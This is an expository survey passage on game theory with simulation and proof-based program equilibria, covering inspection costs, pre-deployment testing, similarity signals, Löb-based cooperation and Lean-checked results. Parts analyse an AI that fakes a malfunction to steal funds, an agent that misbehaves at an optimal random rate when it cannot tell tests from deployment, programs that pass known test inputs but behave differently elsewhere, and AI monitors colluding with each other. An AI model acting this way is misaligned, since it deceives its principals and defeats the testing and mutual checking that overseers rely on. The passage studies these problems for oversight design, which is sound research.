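The programs discussed so far could simulate an opponent as often as they liked, which took computing time but did not reduce their payoffs. In Fortnow's model, each step of computation lowers a player's payoff. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies a simpler case, in which only one player can simulate the other and loses a fixed amount of payoff for doing so.

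In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in the bank and is considering letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. Bobble could instead instruct the AI to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first, the game is:

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
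| --- | --- | --- |
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Alice walks out in every equilibrium, because Bobble would rob her if she trusted it. Suppose Bobble shares some of the AI's code, so that Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and find out what it will do. The AI can't react to being simulated. If Alice simulates it, she trusts the AI when it cooperates and walks out when it defects.

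In the cooperative equilibrium, Alice and the AI, Bobble, both randomize. Alice simulates Bobble with probability 5/6 and trusts it blindly with probability 1/6, while Bobble defects with probability 7/100. If Alice always simulated, Bobble would always cooperate, and she could save the $7,000 cost of simulating by trusting it blindly. But if she always trusted it blindly, Bobble would steal the money.

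Each of these probabilities leaves the other player indifferent. Bobble gets 25 by cooperating. By defecting, it gets 150 if Alice trusts blindly and 0 if she simulates, so the two options are equally good when she trusts blindly with probability 25/150. Simulating costs Alice 7 and saves her 100 whenever Bobble would have defected, so she breaks even when Bobble defects 7% of the time. Alice averages 16.25 and Bobble 25, compared with 0 each if she walks out. Bobble still robs her about 1.2% of the time.

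Alice might seem likely to simulate more often if the price fell. But her inspection rate depends only on Bobble's payoffs of 25 and 150, which the price doesn't affect. At a price of 1, she would want to simulate every time if the AI still defected 7% of the time, and Bobble would respond by defecting less. The players are in equilibrium again when the defection rate has fallen to 1%:

| Price of simulating | AI defects | Alice simulates | Alice's payoff | Bobble's payoff |
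| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 83% | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 83% | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 15% | 83% | 6.25 | 25 |
| Above 20 | — | Never | 0 | 0 |

Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. As the payoff deduction for inspecting changes, the inspector's strategy stays constant and the other player's changes linearly, except at a finite number of values where the equilibrium changes abruptly.

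Even cheap simulation doesn't guarantee cooperation. At a price of 7, there is also an equilibrium in which Alice expects the AI to defect at least 72% of the time, so she walks out without simulating.

In other games, simulation can do harm. It helps both players if lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation, but in a zero-sum game only the inspector can benefit. Even free and optional simulation can hurt the inspector, because the other player can commit to an action that suits them, knowing that the inspector will see it and adapt.

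### Learning the action or only the odds

With pure-strategy simulation, a player learns exactly what the opposing AI will do, even if the AI chooses at random. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík and colleagues compare this with mixed-strategy simulation, which reveals only the probability of each action. If a robot plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, an opponent can win every time using pure-strategy simulation, but mixed-strategy simulation doesn't help because it reveals only that each move has a 1/3 chance.

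The previous section's example of an investor and a borrower's robot comes from this paper. Alice can lend Bob $100,000. If his robot cooperates, each gets 20, and if it defects, she loses 100 and he gains 100. Simulating the robot costs her 2. The two can cooperate most of the time with pure-strategy simulation, as Alice and Bobble did, but not with mixed-strategy simulation.

Bob can keep lowering the robot's cooperation rate as long as Alice would still lend to it. At 85%, her profit still covers the cost of simulating. But she has already paid that cost by the time she sees the result, so she would lend at any rate down to 100/120, or 83.3%. (The paper rounds this to 83.5%.) At that rate, her expected profit from lending is zero, so she has no reason to pay for a simulation. If she doesn't simulate, Bob's best robot always defects. So in the only equilibrium, Alice walks out.

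Kovařík and colleagues extend this result to any game in which the robot observes the inspector's action before choosing its own efficient response. The robot can treat the inspector just well enough after the action Bob prefers to make it worth choosing, and as badly as possible after any other. The inspector then gets no more than they could have secured without simulating.

A further option can restore some trust. Suppose Alice can also lend through a safer but more heavily taxed arrangement:

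| | Alice trusts fully | Alice trusts partially | Alice walks out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Robot cooperates** | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Robot defects** | −100, 100 | −25, 25 | 0, 0 |

Alice now prefers partial trust when the robot's cooperation rate is below 75/85, or 88.2%. Bob keeps the rate at that level because his payoff would fall from about 29 to about 12 if Alice switched to partial trust. At 88.2%, Alice expects a profit of 5.9 from full trust, which is enough to make simulation worthwhile.

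In equilibrium, Bob usually submits the 88.2% robot but sometimes submits one that always defects. Alice sometimes simulates and otherwise chooses partial trust without simulating. The paper doesn't give the frequencies, but they can be calculated. If simulating lowers Alice's payoff by 2, Bob submits the defecting robot 8% of the time and Alice simulates 31% of the time. She averages 3.4 and he averages 17.2. Both get less than the 20 each would get from full cooperation, and Alice gets much less, but both do better than if Alice walked out.

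The theorem behind this example applies only when partial trust has a better ratio of possible gain to possible loss than full trust (here 10/25 against 20/100) and Bob's payoff from full trust is high enough. No simple rule covers all games. Kovařík and colleagues prove that deciding whether mixed-strategy simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both players is NP-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast algorithm.

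Learning less about the opponent can also be better. In one example, two people can start a business together that earns each of them 100. The second partner then locks their own share in an account with a four-letter password. A wrong guess would send the first partner to prison, so the money is safe without simulation. Pure-strategy simulation would reveal the password and let the first partner steal the money. Expecting this, the second partner would refuse to start the business. Mixed-strategy simulation reveals only that the password is random, so the money stays safe. Kovařík and colleagues add a password to the partial-trust game to construct a game in which mixed-strategy simulation makes both players better off and pure-strategy simulation doesn't.

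### An inspector who can commit

Both papers assume that an inspector who has simulated the other player then plays a best response. So Alice never walks out on a robot that would still be profitable to trust, even if a reputation for doing so would make Bob's robots more honest. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge in the earlier paper that this assumption limits how widely their results apply.

The assumption that inspectors best-respond separates these models from the programs in earlier sections. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best response whatever the opponent does, so an inspector who always best-responds would defect regardless of what a simulation showed and would never give up any payoff to run one. The ε-grounded FairBot sustains cooperation because its code makes it reward cooperation as well as punish defection. Cooper and colleagues' programs likewise follow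 the policy in their code, whether or not it is a best response.

If Alice could make such a commitment and Bob could read it before choosing his robot, she could commit to simulating slightly more than 5/6 of the time in the game with Bobble. Bobble would then always cooperate, and Alice would average about 19.2 instead of 16.25. She wouldn't need a new threat, since walking out on an AI that is about to rob her is already her best response.

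With mixed-strategy simulation, Alice needs a retaliation probability too. If Bob's robot defects with probability q and she trusts it, he averages 20 + 80q. Suppose Alice simulates 80% of the time and then walks out with probability

$$\rho(q) = \frac{5q}{1+4q}.$$

Bob then averages exactly 20 whatever q is, and a slightly higher probability would make full cooperation his best choice. Alice would average about 18.4, compared with 0 when she can't commit. If the robot defects 1% of the time, she would have a 4.8% chance of walking out after a simulation, and if it defects a sixth of the time, a 50% chance. Yudkowsky's rule for unfair offers uses the same kind of graduated response.

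These threats work only because they bind Alice. If a robot cooperated 99% of the time, she would lose an expected profit of 18.8 by walking out, so she would rather not do it when the time came. She would also rather skip the simulation, since Bob's robot always cooperates. If Bob chose his robot without knowing her program, she could save the cost of simulating it by trusting it blindly, and the original problem would return.

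When simulation is costly, a program can also do less of it by inspecting rarely and always punishing, instead of always inspecting and punishing rarely. By the earlier condition for the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, the probability of simulating and the probability of punishing a detected defection must multiply to at least 1/3. A program that simulates a third of the time and punishes every defection it detects meets this condition with a third as many simulations, on average, as one that always simulates.

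### Testing before deployment

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes an inspector who follows a fixed rule, testing an agent a random number of times and deploying it only if it behaves well in every test. The agent can't tell a test from deployment and doesn't remember earlier tests. In one example, a deployed agent gets a payoff of 10 for misbehaving and 1 for behaving well. The inspector runs a test with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, runs a second with probability 4/5.

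If an agent that fails a test gets nothing, this rule deters very little. An agent that always misbehaves gets an average payoff of 2, because 20% of the time there is no test, while one that always behaves well gets 1. The agent does best by randomly misbehaving about 45% of the time, which gives it an average of 2.4.

Suppose the inspector always runs n tests and the agent misbehaves with probability q. The agent's average payoff is then (1 + 9q)(1 − q)ⁿ. For small q, misbehaving gains the agent about 9q and loses it about nq, so the inspector needs at least nine tests to make good behaviour the agent's best choice. Eight tests would catch an agent that always misbehaves, but an agent that misbehaved occasionally would still average slightly more than one that never did.

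### A single number for similarity

An inspector may also have only partial information about an opponent. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study programs that receive only a number indicating how different they are from each other. The number could come from a mediator, or the agents might know that their owners built them from the same code.

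Their simplest example uses the standard Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player submits a threshold, and their program cooperates if the difference it observes is at most that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. If both players choose a threshold of 1, they always cooperate.

Suppose player 1 lowers its threshold to 0.9. Both programs now observe 0.1 plus noise. Player 1's program defects when the noise exceeds 0.8, which is 20% of the time, and player 2's defects when it exceeds 0.9, which is 10% of the time. Player 1 gains 0.2 from its own defections and loses 0.3 from player 2's. The noise has the same effect as retaliating with some probability. Player 2 defects half as often as player 1, and in this game a third as often would be enough to deter player 1.

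Any lower threshold above 0 is also an equilibrium if both players choose it, so players who both chose 0.6 would cooperate only 60% of the time. The possible equilibria also depend on the distribution of the noise. If cooperating adds 2 to the other player's payoff instead of 3, and the noise is normally distributed, the players cooperate at most half the time in every equilibrium of these threshold programs.

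Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that the right measure of difference gives a folk theorem as broad as the one for readable source code. Their proof needs only a yes-or-no signal of whether both players submitted the agreed programs. Whoever produces the signal essentially runs CliqueBot's check.

More natural similarity measures rule out many unfair outcomes. Suppose the game is symmetric with additively separable payoffs, and players can choose any behaviour while appearing as different as possible. Suppose also that the measure treats both players alike and never rates any program as more similar to a given program than an exact copy of it. Then the best equilibrium, if there is one, gives both players the same payoff, because a player who was getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's program. Tennenholtz's theorem, by contrast, allows outcomes in which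 one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether programs can learn to cooperate this way by training pairs of neural networks on a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, in which full cooperation gives each player −1 and full defection −5. The two networks took turns adjusting to each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. In another 28 runs, each network first trained to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents. In 26 of these runs, the pair reached a partly cooperative equilibrium, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77.

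The pretrained networks cooperated almost fully at first but partly unlearned this as they adjusted to each other. The pretraining taught them to distinguish copies from random networks, which may not prepare them for an uncooperative opponent that has itself been trained.

### How much transparency is enough?

In Duclaux and colleagues' model, a designer can vary how much a program learns about its opponent. The program receives a belief, which assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be. At the extremes, the belief either identifies the opponent with certainty, as in an ordinary program game, or is the same for every opponent and reveals nothing.

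Partial information helps only if it reveals something about behaviour. Suppose each player can replace their program with another that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player wants. Duclaux and colleagues prove that non-randomized equilibria then give exactly the same outcomes as those of the base game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players defect. Testing a program on a known set of inputs has this weakness, because the program can behave well on those inputs and differently on all others.

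The experiments use eight programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two each play a fixed action, four run the opponent against fixed test programs, and two search for proofs about the opponent. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. The belief puts more weight on programs that resemble the actual opponent. One version measures resemblance by counting how many of the eight programs the two being compared treat differently as opponents. The other compares the structure of their source code.

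Duclaux and colleagues measure transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes, and vary it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They also vary how cautious the programs are. At a caution level of 0.8, a program cooperates only if it assigns at least 80% probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with if it could identify them.

For each combination, they list all the equilibria and simulate populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. At each caution level in the table, full cooperation first becomes an equilibrium at a certain level of transparency and remains one at every higher level:

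| Caution level | Transparency needed, behaviour signal | Transparency needed, code signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The simulated populations switch at the same thresholds. With the behaviour signal and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium gives mutual defection when transparency is 0.47, and every population reaches full cooperation when it is 0.48. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges with the behaviour signal, where they cycle without settling and cooperate with each other about 20% of the time.

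Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, so whether populations switch to cooperation depends on how they evolve as well as on transparency. The thresholds also depend on an unsolved question about the length of certain proofs, which determines how some pairs of programs play. The table assumes one answer; under the other, populations still cooperate fully at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels cooperative equilibria also appear and disappear at lower transparency.

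None of the eight programs randomizes, so the experiments don't show whether retaliating with some probability would make cooperation possible with less transparency. Duclaux and colleagues might not consider that an improvement, because they use mutual cooperation as a model of collusion between AI agents that are supposed to check one another. They suggest that designers may need to limit what such agents can learn about each other.

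## Can a program retaliate on the basis of proof instead of simulation?

Two of the eight programs in Duclaux and colleagues' experiments predict their opponent's action by searching for a formal proof of what it will do, without running its code. A formal proof is a text in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by fixed rules, so a computer can check it. The axioms are usually those of Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the whole numbers. Arithmetic can describe programs because any program can be encoded as a number, which turns a claim about its output into a claim about numbers.

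The basic proof-based program cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It is also called FairBot, although it works differently from the ε-grounded FairBot. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, give the version with a limit on proof length the name DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation":

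```
DUPOC(opponent):
    search all proofs of up to k characters for a proof that
        opponent(DUPOC) = Cooperate
    if there is one:
        return Cooperate
    return Defect
```

An extra space in the opponent's code doesn't affect DUPOC's decision. If its axioms are sound, meaning they prove only true statements, DUPOC never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. DefectBot therefore gets 1 against DUPOC in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with 1.3 against the ε-grounded FairBot at ε = 0.1.

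### Why two copies cooperate

Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if k is large enough. This is surprising because each program cooperates only after finding a proof that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first, so both searches seem bound to fail. When Critch, Dennis and Russell asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the copies would do, around 95% predicted defection.

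In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld describes a slightly different program whose cooperation with its copy is easier to understand. It looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Against a copy, both halves of that sentence mean the same thing, so the proof is trivial.

DUPOC has to prove unconditionally that its opponent cooperates. This is possible because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that if a system of axioms can prove the sentence "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. So a system can prove that its proofs of a statement are reliable only if it can prove that statement anyway.

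Let P be the statement that both copies of DUPOC cooperate. If P has a short enough proof, each copy will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. PA can derive this from the programs' code, so it proves "if P is provable, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, PA also proves P, so both copies find the proof and cooperate.

This may seem like a trick, so it helps to see how the proof of Löb's theorem works in this case. Critch and colleagues outline it in four steps, which amount to the following:

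1. Logicians have a standard method for writing sentences that refer to themselves. Use it to write a sentence S that means "if S is provable, both copies cooperate".
2. Suppose S is provable. PA can check the proof, so it can also prove that S is provable. Together, these give a proof that both copies cooperate.
3. The copies find that proof and cooperate. Steps 2 and 3 have therefore shown that if S is provable, both copies cooperate. But that is what S means, so they have proved S.
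4. Since S is provable, both copies cooperate.

The programs don't loop because neither runs the other. The circularity is inside one logical sentence, and the proof that uses that sentence is finite.

### Limits on proof length

The first FairBot had no limit on its search. Levine credits the proof that it cooperates with itself to Barász, Christiano and colleagues in 2014. A real program has to stop searching eventually, and it isn't obvious that Löb's theorem still holds with a limit. Critch showed that a version of it does in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). Let P(k) be a statement about programs whose limit is k. Suppose the system can prove, for all large enough k, that P(k) is true if P(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Then the system can also prove P(k) for every k above some threshold, as long as f(k) grows fast enough.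 For two copies of DUPOC, f(k) is k. In the 2022 version, f has to grow faster than the logarithm of k. A proof about these programs has to include the number k, which takes about log k characters to write, so a large enough limit leaves room for the rest of the proof.

The two programs don't need the same limit or the same code. Critch proves that two programs cooperate if both limits are large enough and each program cooperates whenever it can find a proof that the other cooperates. Each program searches for proofs up to its limit plus an allowance for the length of the other's code.

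The theorem doesn't give the threshold, and Levine lists finding an explicit value as an open problem. An AI model checking that problem in 2026 found a gap in the published proof of Critch's theorem. Critch corrected one of the theorem's assumptions in July of that year.

Searching for a proof takes far longer than checking one. If proofs used only two symbols, there would be about 10³⁰¹ texts of 1,000 characters to try. Critch and colleagues argue that the order of the search doesn't affect the outcome. If both programs tried the known proof of mutual cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues also conjecture that existing proof software could run DUPOC against itself on an ordinary computer. Duclaux and colleagues consider the full search impractical, so they prove what such programs do instead of running them.

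### Punishment by default

DUPOC has no separate instruction to punish. It defects whenever its proof search fails. The search can fail because the opponent will defect, or because the opponent will cooperate but its cooperation is too hard to prove within k characters. In the second case, DUPOC gets 4 and the opponent gets 0, which is less than the 1 it would have got by defecting. Unlike the random errors discussed earlier, this mistaken retaliation happens every time the same two programs meet.

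A large neural network is likely to be such an opponent. A complete record of its calculations would prove what it outputs, but that record could run to billions of steps, and a search through possible proofs would never reach it. Oesterheld likes the proof-based approach but wonders which programs one can prove things about in practice. He and Filan both think of the proofs as a model of agents with good beliefs about each other. Filan hopes that something like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs, though neither claims to know that it does.

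Critch and colleagues present punishing unreadable opponents as an advantage, because it rewards owners for writing programs whose cooperation is easy to verify. That incentive is reasonable for someone choosing between tidy and messy code, but less useful if every capable program available is a neural network.

Could random punishment help? Suppose DUPOC defected with probability ρ when its search failed and otherwise cooperated. Two copies would still cooperate, by the same argument as before. The payoffs to the opponent, from a new calculation, are:

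| Opponent | Payoff | At ρ = 1 | At ρ = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperates, and DUPOC can prove it | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperates, but DUPOC can't prove it | 3 − 3ρ | 0 | 1.8 |
| Defects | 4 − 3ρ | 1 | 2.8 |

Leniency makes the mistake less harmful, and a ρ of at least 1/3 still deters players who could submit a provably cooperative program. But a player who can only submit unreadable programs gains 1 by defecting, whatever ρ is, because DUPOC treats all unreadable programs alike. The ε-grounded FairBot doesn't have this problem because it only has to run the program. With ρ = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, an unreadable program gets 3 for cooperating and 2.92 for defecting.

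### Giving the benefit of the doubt

Reversing the default is another way to protect honest but unreadable opponents. CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection") defects only if it can prove that its opponent will defect. It never defects against an opponent that cooperates, so it seems nicer than DUPOC.

But two copies of CUPOD defect against each other. Oesterheld points out that the logic doesn't depend on which action is the good one. If two programs each output A after proving that the other outputs A, and B otherwise, Löb's theorem implies that both output A. Action A is cooperation for DUPOC and defection for CUPOD. CUPOD also cooperates with any defector that is too hard to analyse.

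Critch and colleagues apply this to human institutions. Two institutions might cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If they became more transparent, each might correctly predict that the other would defect, and defect for that reason.

A third design, DIMCID, has a protective rule that backfires. It defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues wrote that it cooperates with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that it defects against every program once its limit is large enough. Suppose there is a proof that DIMCID defects. Then "I cooperate" is false, and in logic "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so DIMCID can prove its condition and defects. Because a proof that DIMCID defects would make it defect, Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists, whatever the opponent's code.

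### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues listed the outcome of DUPOC against CUPOD as an open problem. They conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

The two programs look like mirror images, with cooperation and defection swapped, but they share a proof checker in which the actions are not swapped. If the symmetry were exact, the programs would have to take opposite actions, and DUPOC would be the one to defect because it never cooperates with a defector. With the shared checker, a statement about cooperation might, for example, have a slightly shorter proof than the matching statement about defection. Under a strict limit on proof length, that difference could decide whether a search succeeds.

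In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues proved the conjecture for a proof system they built to be symmetric. It extends PA with one symbol for each action and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. The system also includes the swapped version of that axiom, so swapping the two symbols throughout any proof gives another valid proof of the same length.

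Suppose DUPOC finds a proof that CUPOD cooperates with it. Swapping the actions gives an equally long proof that DUPOC defects against CUPOD, which is what CUPOD searches for. The same swap turns any proof CUPOD finds into one for DUPOC, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate with a defector, which is impossible. So both fail, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. This holds for every k, as long as both programs have the same limit.

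In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, DUPOC gets 4 and CUPOD gets 0. DUPOC again retaliates by mistake, this time against an opponent whose code is only a few lines long. CUPOD does cooperate, but no proof of this fits within DUPOC's limit, however large that limit is. This result applies to this specific proof system, and other systems would need a separate argument.

### Proving that a search fails

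CUPOD cooperates with DUPOC only because its own search for a proof fails. Proving that such a search fails is a recurring problem for these programs, and it matters for PrudentBot. PrudentBot fixes an apparent weakness of DUPOC, which cooperates with CooperateBot even though it could safely defect. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it.

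FairBot should pass both tests. But to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot's search fails, meaning that PA has no proof of the false statement that DefectBot cooperates. A contradictory system proves every statement, so a proof that PA can't prove this one would also show that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. The original PrudentBot therefore runs its second search in a stronger system, PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent.

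When searches have a limit, PA can prove that a particular search fails, in principle by checking every proof within the limit. But Duclaux and colleagues show that a proof of failure can't always fit within the limit of the search itself. Their example is a program that looks for a proof that it defects, cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be of a false statement. So it defects. A proof that the search fails would also prove that the program defects, so if it fitted within the limit, the program would have found it.

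How much longer such proofs must be depends on whether a system can prove in about n symbols that it has no proof of a contradiction up to n symbols long, which is an unsolved problem. Some of the outcomes in Duclaux and colleagues' transparency experiments depend on the same problem. Their PrudentBot uses one limit for both searches and defects against CooperateBot as intended. When it plays DUPOC or a copy of itself, both programs cooperate if the short proofs exist and defect if they don't, so PrudentBot might punish its own copy.

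### Checking the results by computer

Arguments about proofs of proofs are easy to get wrong, as the gap in Critch's theorem and the mistake about DIMCID show. Duclaux and colleagues therefore wrote their proofs in Lean 4, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines over about two months. A reader who trusts the checker and the underlying logic library needs to examine only ten definitions to know what the theorems mean.

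About 96,000 of those lines prove one ingredient of the bounded Löb's theorem. Critch and colleagues assumed that a system can verify a proof of length n with another proof whose length is proportional to n. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker version, in which the length grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. The weaker version is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs that are very short compared with k. Their library covers 12 programs, which form 78 pairs, including each program paired with itself. It settles the outcome for 69 pairs, and the other nine depend on the unsolved problem about consistency proofs.

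An earlier workshop paper by most of the same team, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026), tested how much of this work AI agents could do. The team first wrote proofs by hand for all 45 pairs of nine programs. They then built a system of AI agents that turns a plain-language description of a strategy into a Lean theorem about how that strategy plays, with a proof. The system proved 40 of the 45 results without help. This could eventually make proof-based programs more practical, because owners could publish proofs with their code and opponents would only have to check them.

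### Proofs about programs that randomize

Proofs can also be about probabilities. Critch and colleagues define a program, PDUPOC, which looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q, and otherwise it defects. The Löb argument works as before, with "cooperates with probability at least q" in place of "cooperates". Two copies with q = 0.95 reach mutual cooperation at least 90% of the time, or 90.25% if their random numbers are independent.

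In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, an opponent facing this program does best by cooperating exactly 95% of the time, for an average payoff of 2.90. Always cooperating would give it 2.85. If it cooperated 94% of the time, PDUPOC would always defect and the opponent would get 0.06.

A program that simulates its opponent needs about 11,000 runs to reliably distinguish a 95% cooperator from a 94% cooperator, while one that uses proof needs no runs if the probability of cooperating is written in the opponent's code. Errors also spread less between two DUPOCs, which use proof, because neither copies a simulated output. If 1% of outputs flip at random, two DUPOCs defect 1% of the time, compared with 34% for two ε-grounded FairBots with ε = 0.01.

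PDUPOC's punishment is all or nothing, but a program could retaliate in proportion. It could search for a proof that the opponent always cooperates, then that it cooperates at least 90% of the time, then 80%, and so on, and cooperate with the highest probability it can prove. Two copies would always cooperate, because Löb's theorem applies to the first search. The later searches would work against simple opponents that choose at random. They might not work against another program of this kind whose first search had failed, because predicting its behaviour would require a proof of that failure. Critch and colleagues raise the same difficulty for a program that aims for a second-best outcome when it can't prove the best one.

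### Which outcomes can proofs sustain?

None of these works proves a folk theorem for proof-based programs. It is an open question whether such programs could match correlated π-bots if they also shared random numbers, but some cases are easy to work out.

In the pirate game, simulation-based programs with only private random numbers can't sustain full cooperation. Suppose each program instead cooperates if it can prove that the other two always cooperate, and otherwise hires a lawyer. By Löb's theorem, three such programs cooperate and get 10 each. If one pirate's program defects with any positive probability, neither of the others can prove that it always cooperates, so both hire lawyers every time and the defector gets 9. A proof covers all of a program's possible random numbers at once, so the punishers don't have to observe the same ones.

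Shared random numbers also allow lotteries. In Kalai and colleagues' fighting game, where a lone fighter gets 10 and two fighters get 2 each, a shared coin can decide who fights. Each program follows the coin if it can prove that the other does so for both heads and tails, and otherwise fights. Each player then averages 5, and a player who ever disobeys the coin gets at most 2. The proof must cover both results because, if the programs checked only the actual toss, a player could fight after losing it and get 2 instead of 0, raising their average to 6.

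The same construction seems to work for any two-player game. With three or more players, the problem of assigning blame returns. In Cooper and colleagues' blame game, player 1 has to punish whichever of the other two defected first. If player 2's program defects, player 3's program can't prove that everyone is cooperating, so it defects too. Player 1's program then can't prove that either of them cooperates. To clear player 3, it would need to prove that player 3 defects only because its proof search failed, and it is unknown how long such a proof would have to be.

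## Do independently written programs cooperate with each other?

Two programs of the same design can usually cooperate, whether they run each other's code or search for proofs about it. But players who write their programs separately may choose different designs. In his 2022 note, Oesterheld checks how five designs for the Prisoner's Dilemma play against one another. CliqueBot defects against the other four because their texts differ from its own. The other four cooperate with one another. They are the ε-grounded FairBot, DUPOC, a modified PrudentBot, and CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" and otherwise defects.

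### Simulation meets proof

The simplest mixed pair is CIMCIC and the ε-grounded FairBot. FairBot either cooperates or copies its opponent's action, so if CIMCIC cooperates, FairBot does too, whatever random number it draws. CIMCIC can prove this from FairBot's code, so it cooperates, and FairBot does too.

DUPOC cooperates only if it finds an unconditional proof that FairBot cooperates. If such a proof exists, DUPOC finds it and cooperates, and FairBot then cooperates too. So if "FairBot cooperates" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate. The argument is almost the same as for two copies of DUPOC, because playing against FairBot is like playing against a copy of oneself.

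FairBot's randomness adds little difficulty to the proof. Its random bits lead it either to cooperate outright or to run its opponent, so a proof that handles both cases covers every possible string of bits.

The programs can't keep calling each other forever, because DUPOC and CIMCIC never run FairBot's code. FairBot makes at most one call, but it has to wait for the other program's proof search to finish. Oesterheld's note mostly sets aside the limits on proof length that a real program would need.

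### How strict should PrudentBot be?

The original PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot, so it would defect against the ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld relaxes the test to require only that the opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The ε-grounded FairBot passes if θ is at most 1 − ε.

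At ε = 0.1, a PrudentBot with θ = 0.9 cooperates with FairBot, and each gets 3. With θ = 0.95, PrudentBot defects and averages 1.3, while FairBot averages 0.9.

Any two of the four designs form an equilibrium if ε is at most 2/3 and θ is at most 1 − ε, because no program can get more than 3 against any of them.

DUPOC and CIMCIC still cooperate with a FairBot that retaliates only with probability ρ, since their proofs depend only on how it responds to cooperation. But this FairBot defects against DefectBot with probability (1 − ε)ρ, which is 0.36 at ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.4, so a PrudentBot with θ = 0.9 would defect against it.

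A better threshold in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma is 1/3, the lowest rate of punishment that deters defection. A PrudentBot with a stricter threshold punishes some programs just for being lenient.

### Where compatibility ends

Oesterheld's result covers only the Prisoner's Dilemma, and only the outcome in which both players always cooperate. Programmers working independently would probably all aim for that outcome, but other games may have no such obvious target.

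In Kalai and colleagues' fighting game, for example, the players do best if exactly one of them fights. Suppose both players submit correlated π-bots, which use shared random numbers to agree on a time step. Player 1's program is written for player 1 to fight on odd steps and player 2 on even ones, while player 2's program is written for the reverse, so both fight on step 1. On every later step, each program detects that the other fought out of turn and fights to punish it. The players get 2 each instead of about 5, although the programs have the same design and either schedule would have been fair.

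Programs can also differ in what they punish. A correlated π-bot may punish any use of private random numbers. An ε-grounded FairBot that decides whether to simulate by using a private random number would do this every time it ran, so the π-bot would defect against it on every time step after the first. A program that cooperates by default may also not get cooperation in return. CUPOD, which defects only if it can prove that its opponent will, gets a payoff of 0 against DUPOC.

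### Different values of ε

Even programs with the same agreement can fail if their values of ε differ. Cooper and colleagues prove that correlated π-bots still halt in this case, but the bots match a repeated game only if they use the same ε.

Suppose both programs in the fighting game now expect player 1 to fight on odd steps, but program 1 uses ε = 0.1 and program 2 uses ε = 0.05. The shared sequence begins 0.62, 0.07, 0.04. Program 1 stops at 0.07, on step 2, and program 2 stops at 0.04, on step 3.

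Both programs simulate the game with the first number removed, so that the sequence starts at 0.07. In this simulation, program 1 is on step 1, program 2 is on step 2, and both fight. Program 1 records the result as round 1, in which player 2 had no right to fight, while program 2 records it as round 2, in which player 1 had no right to fight. So each program mistakenly punishes the other, even though neither contains a bug, and each player gets 2.

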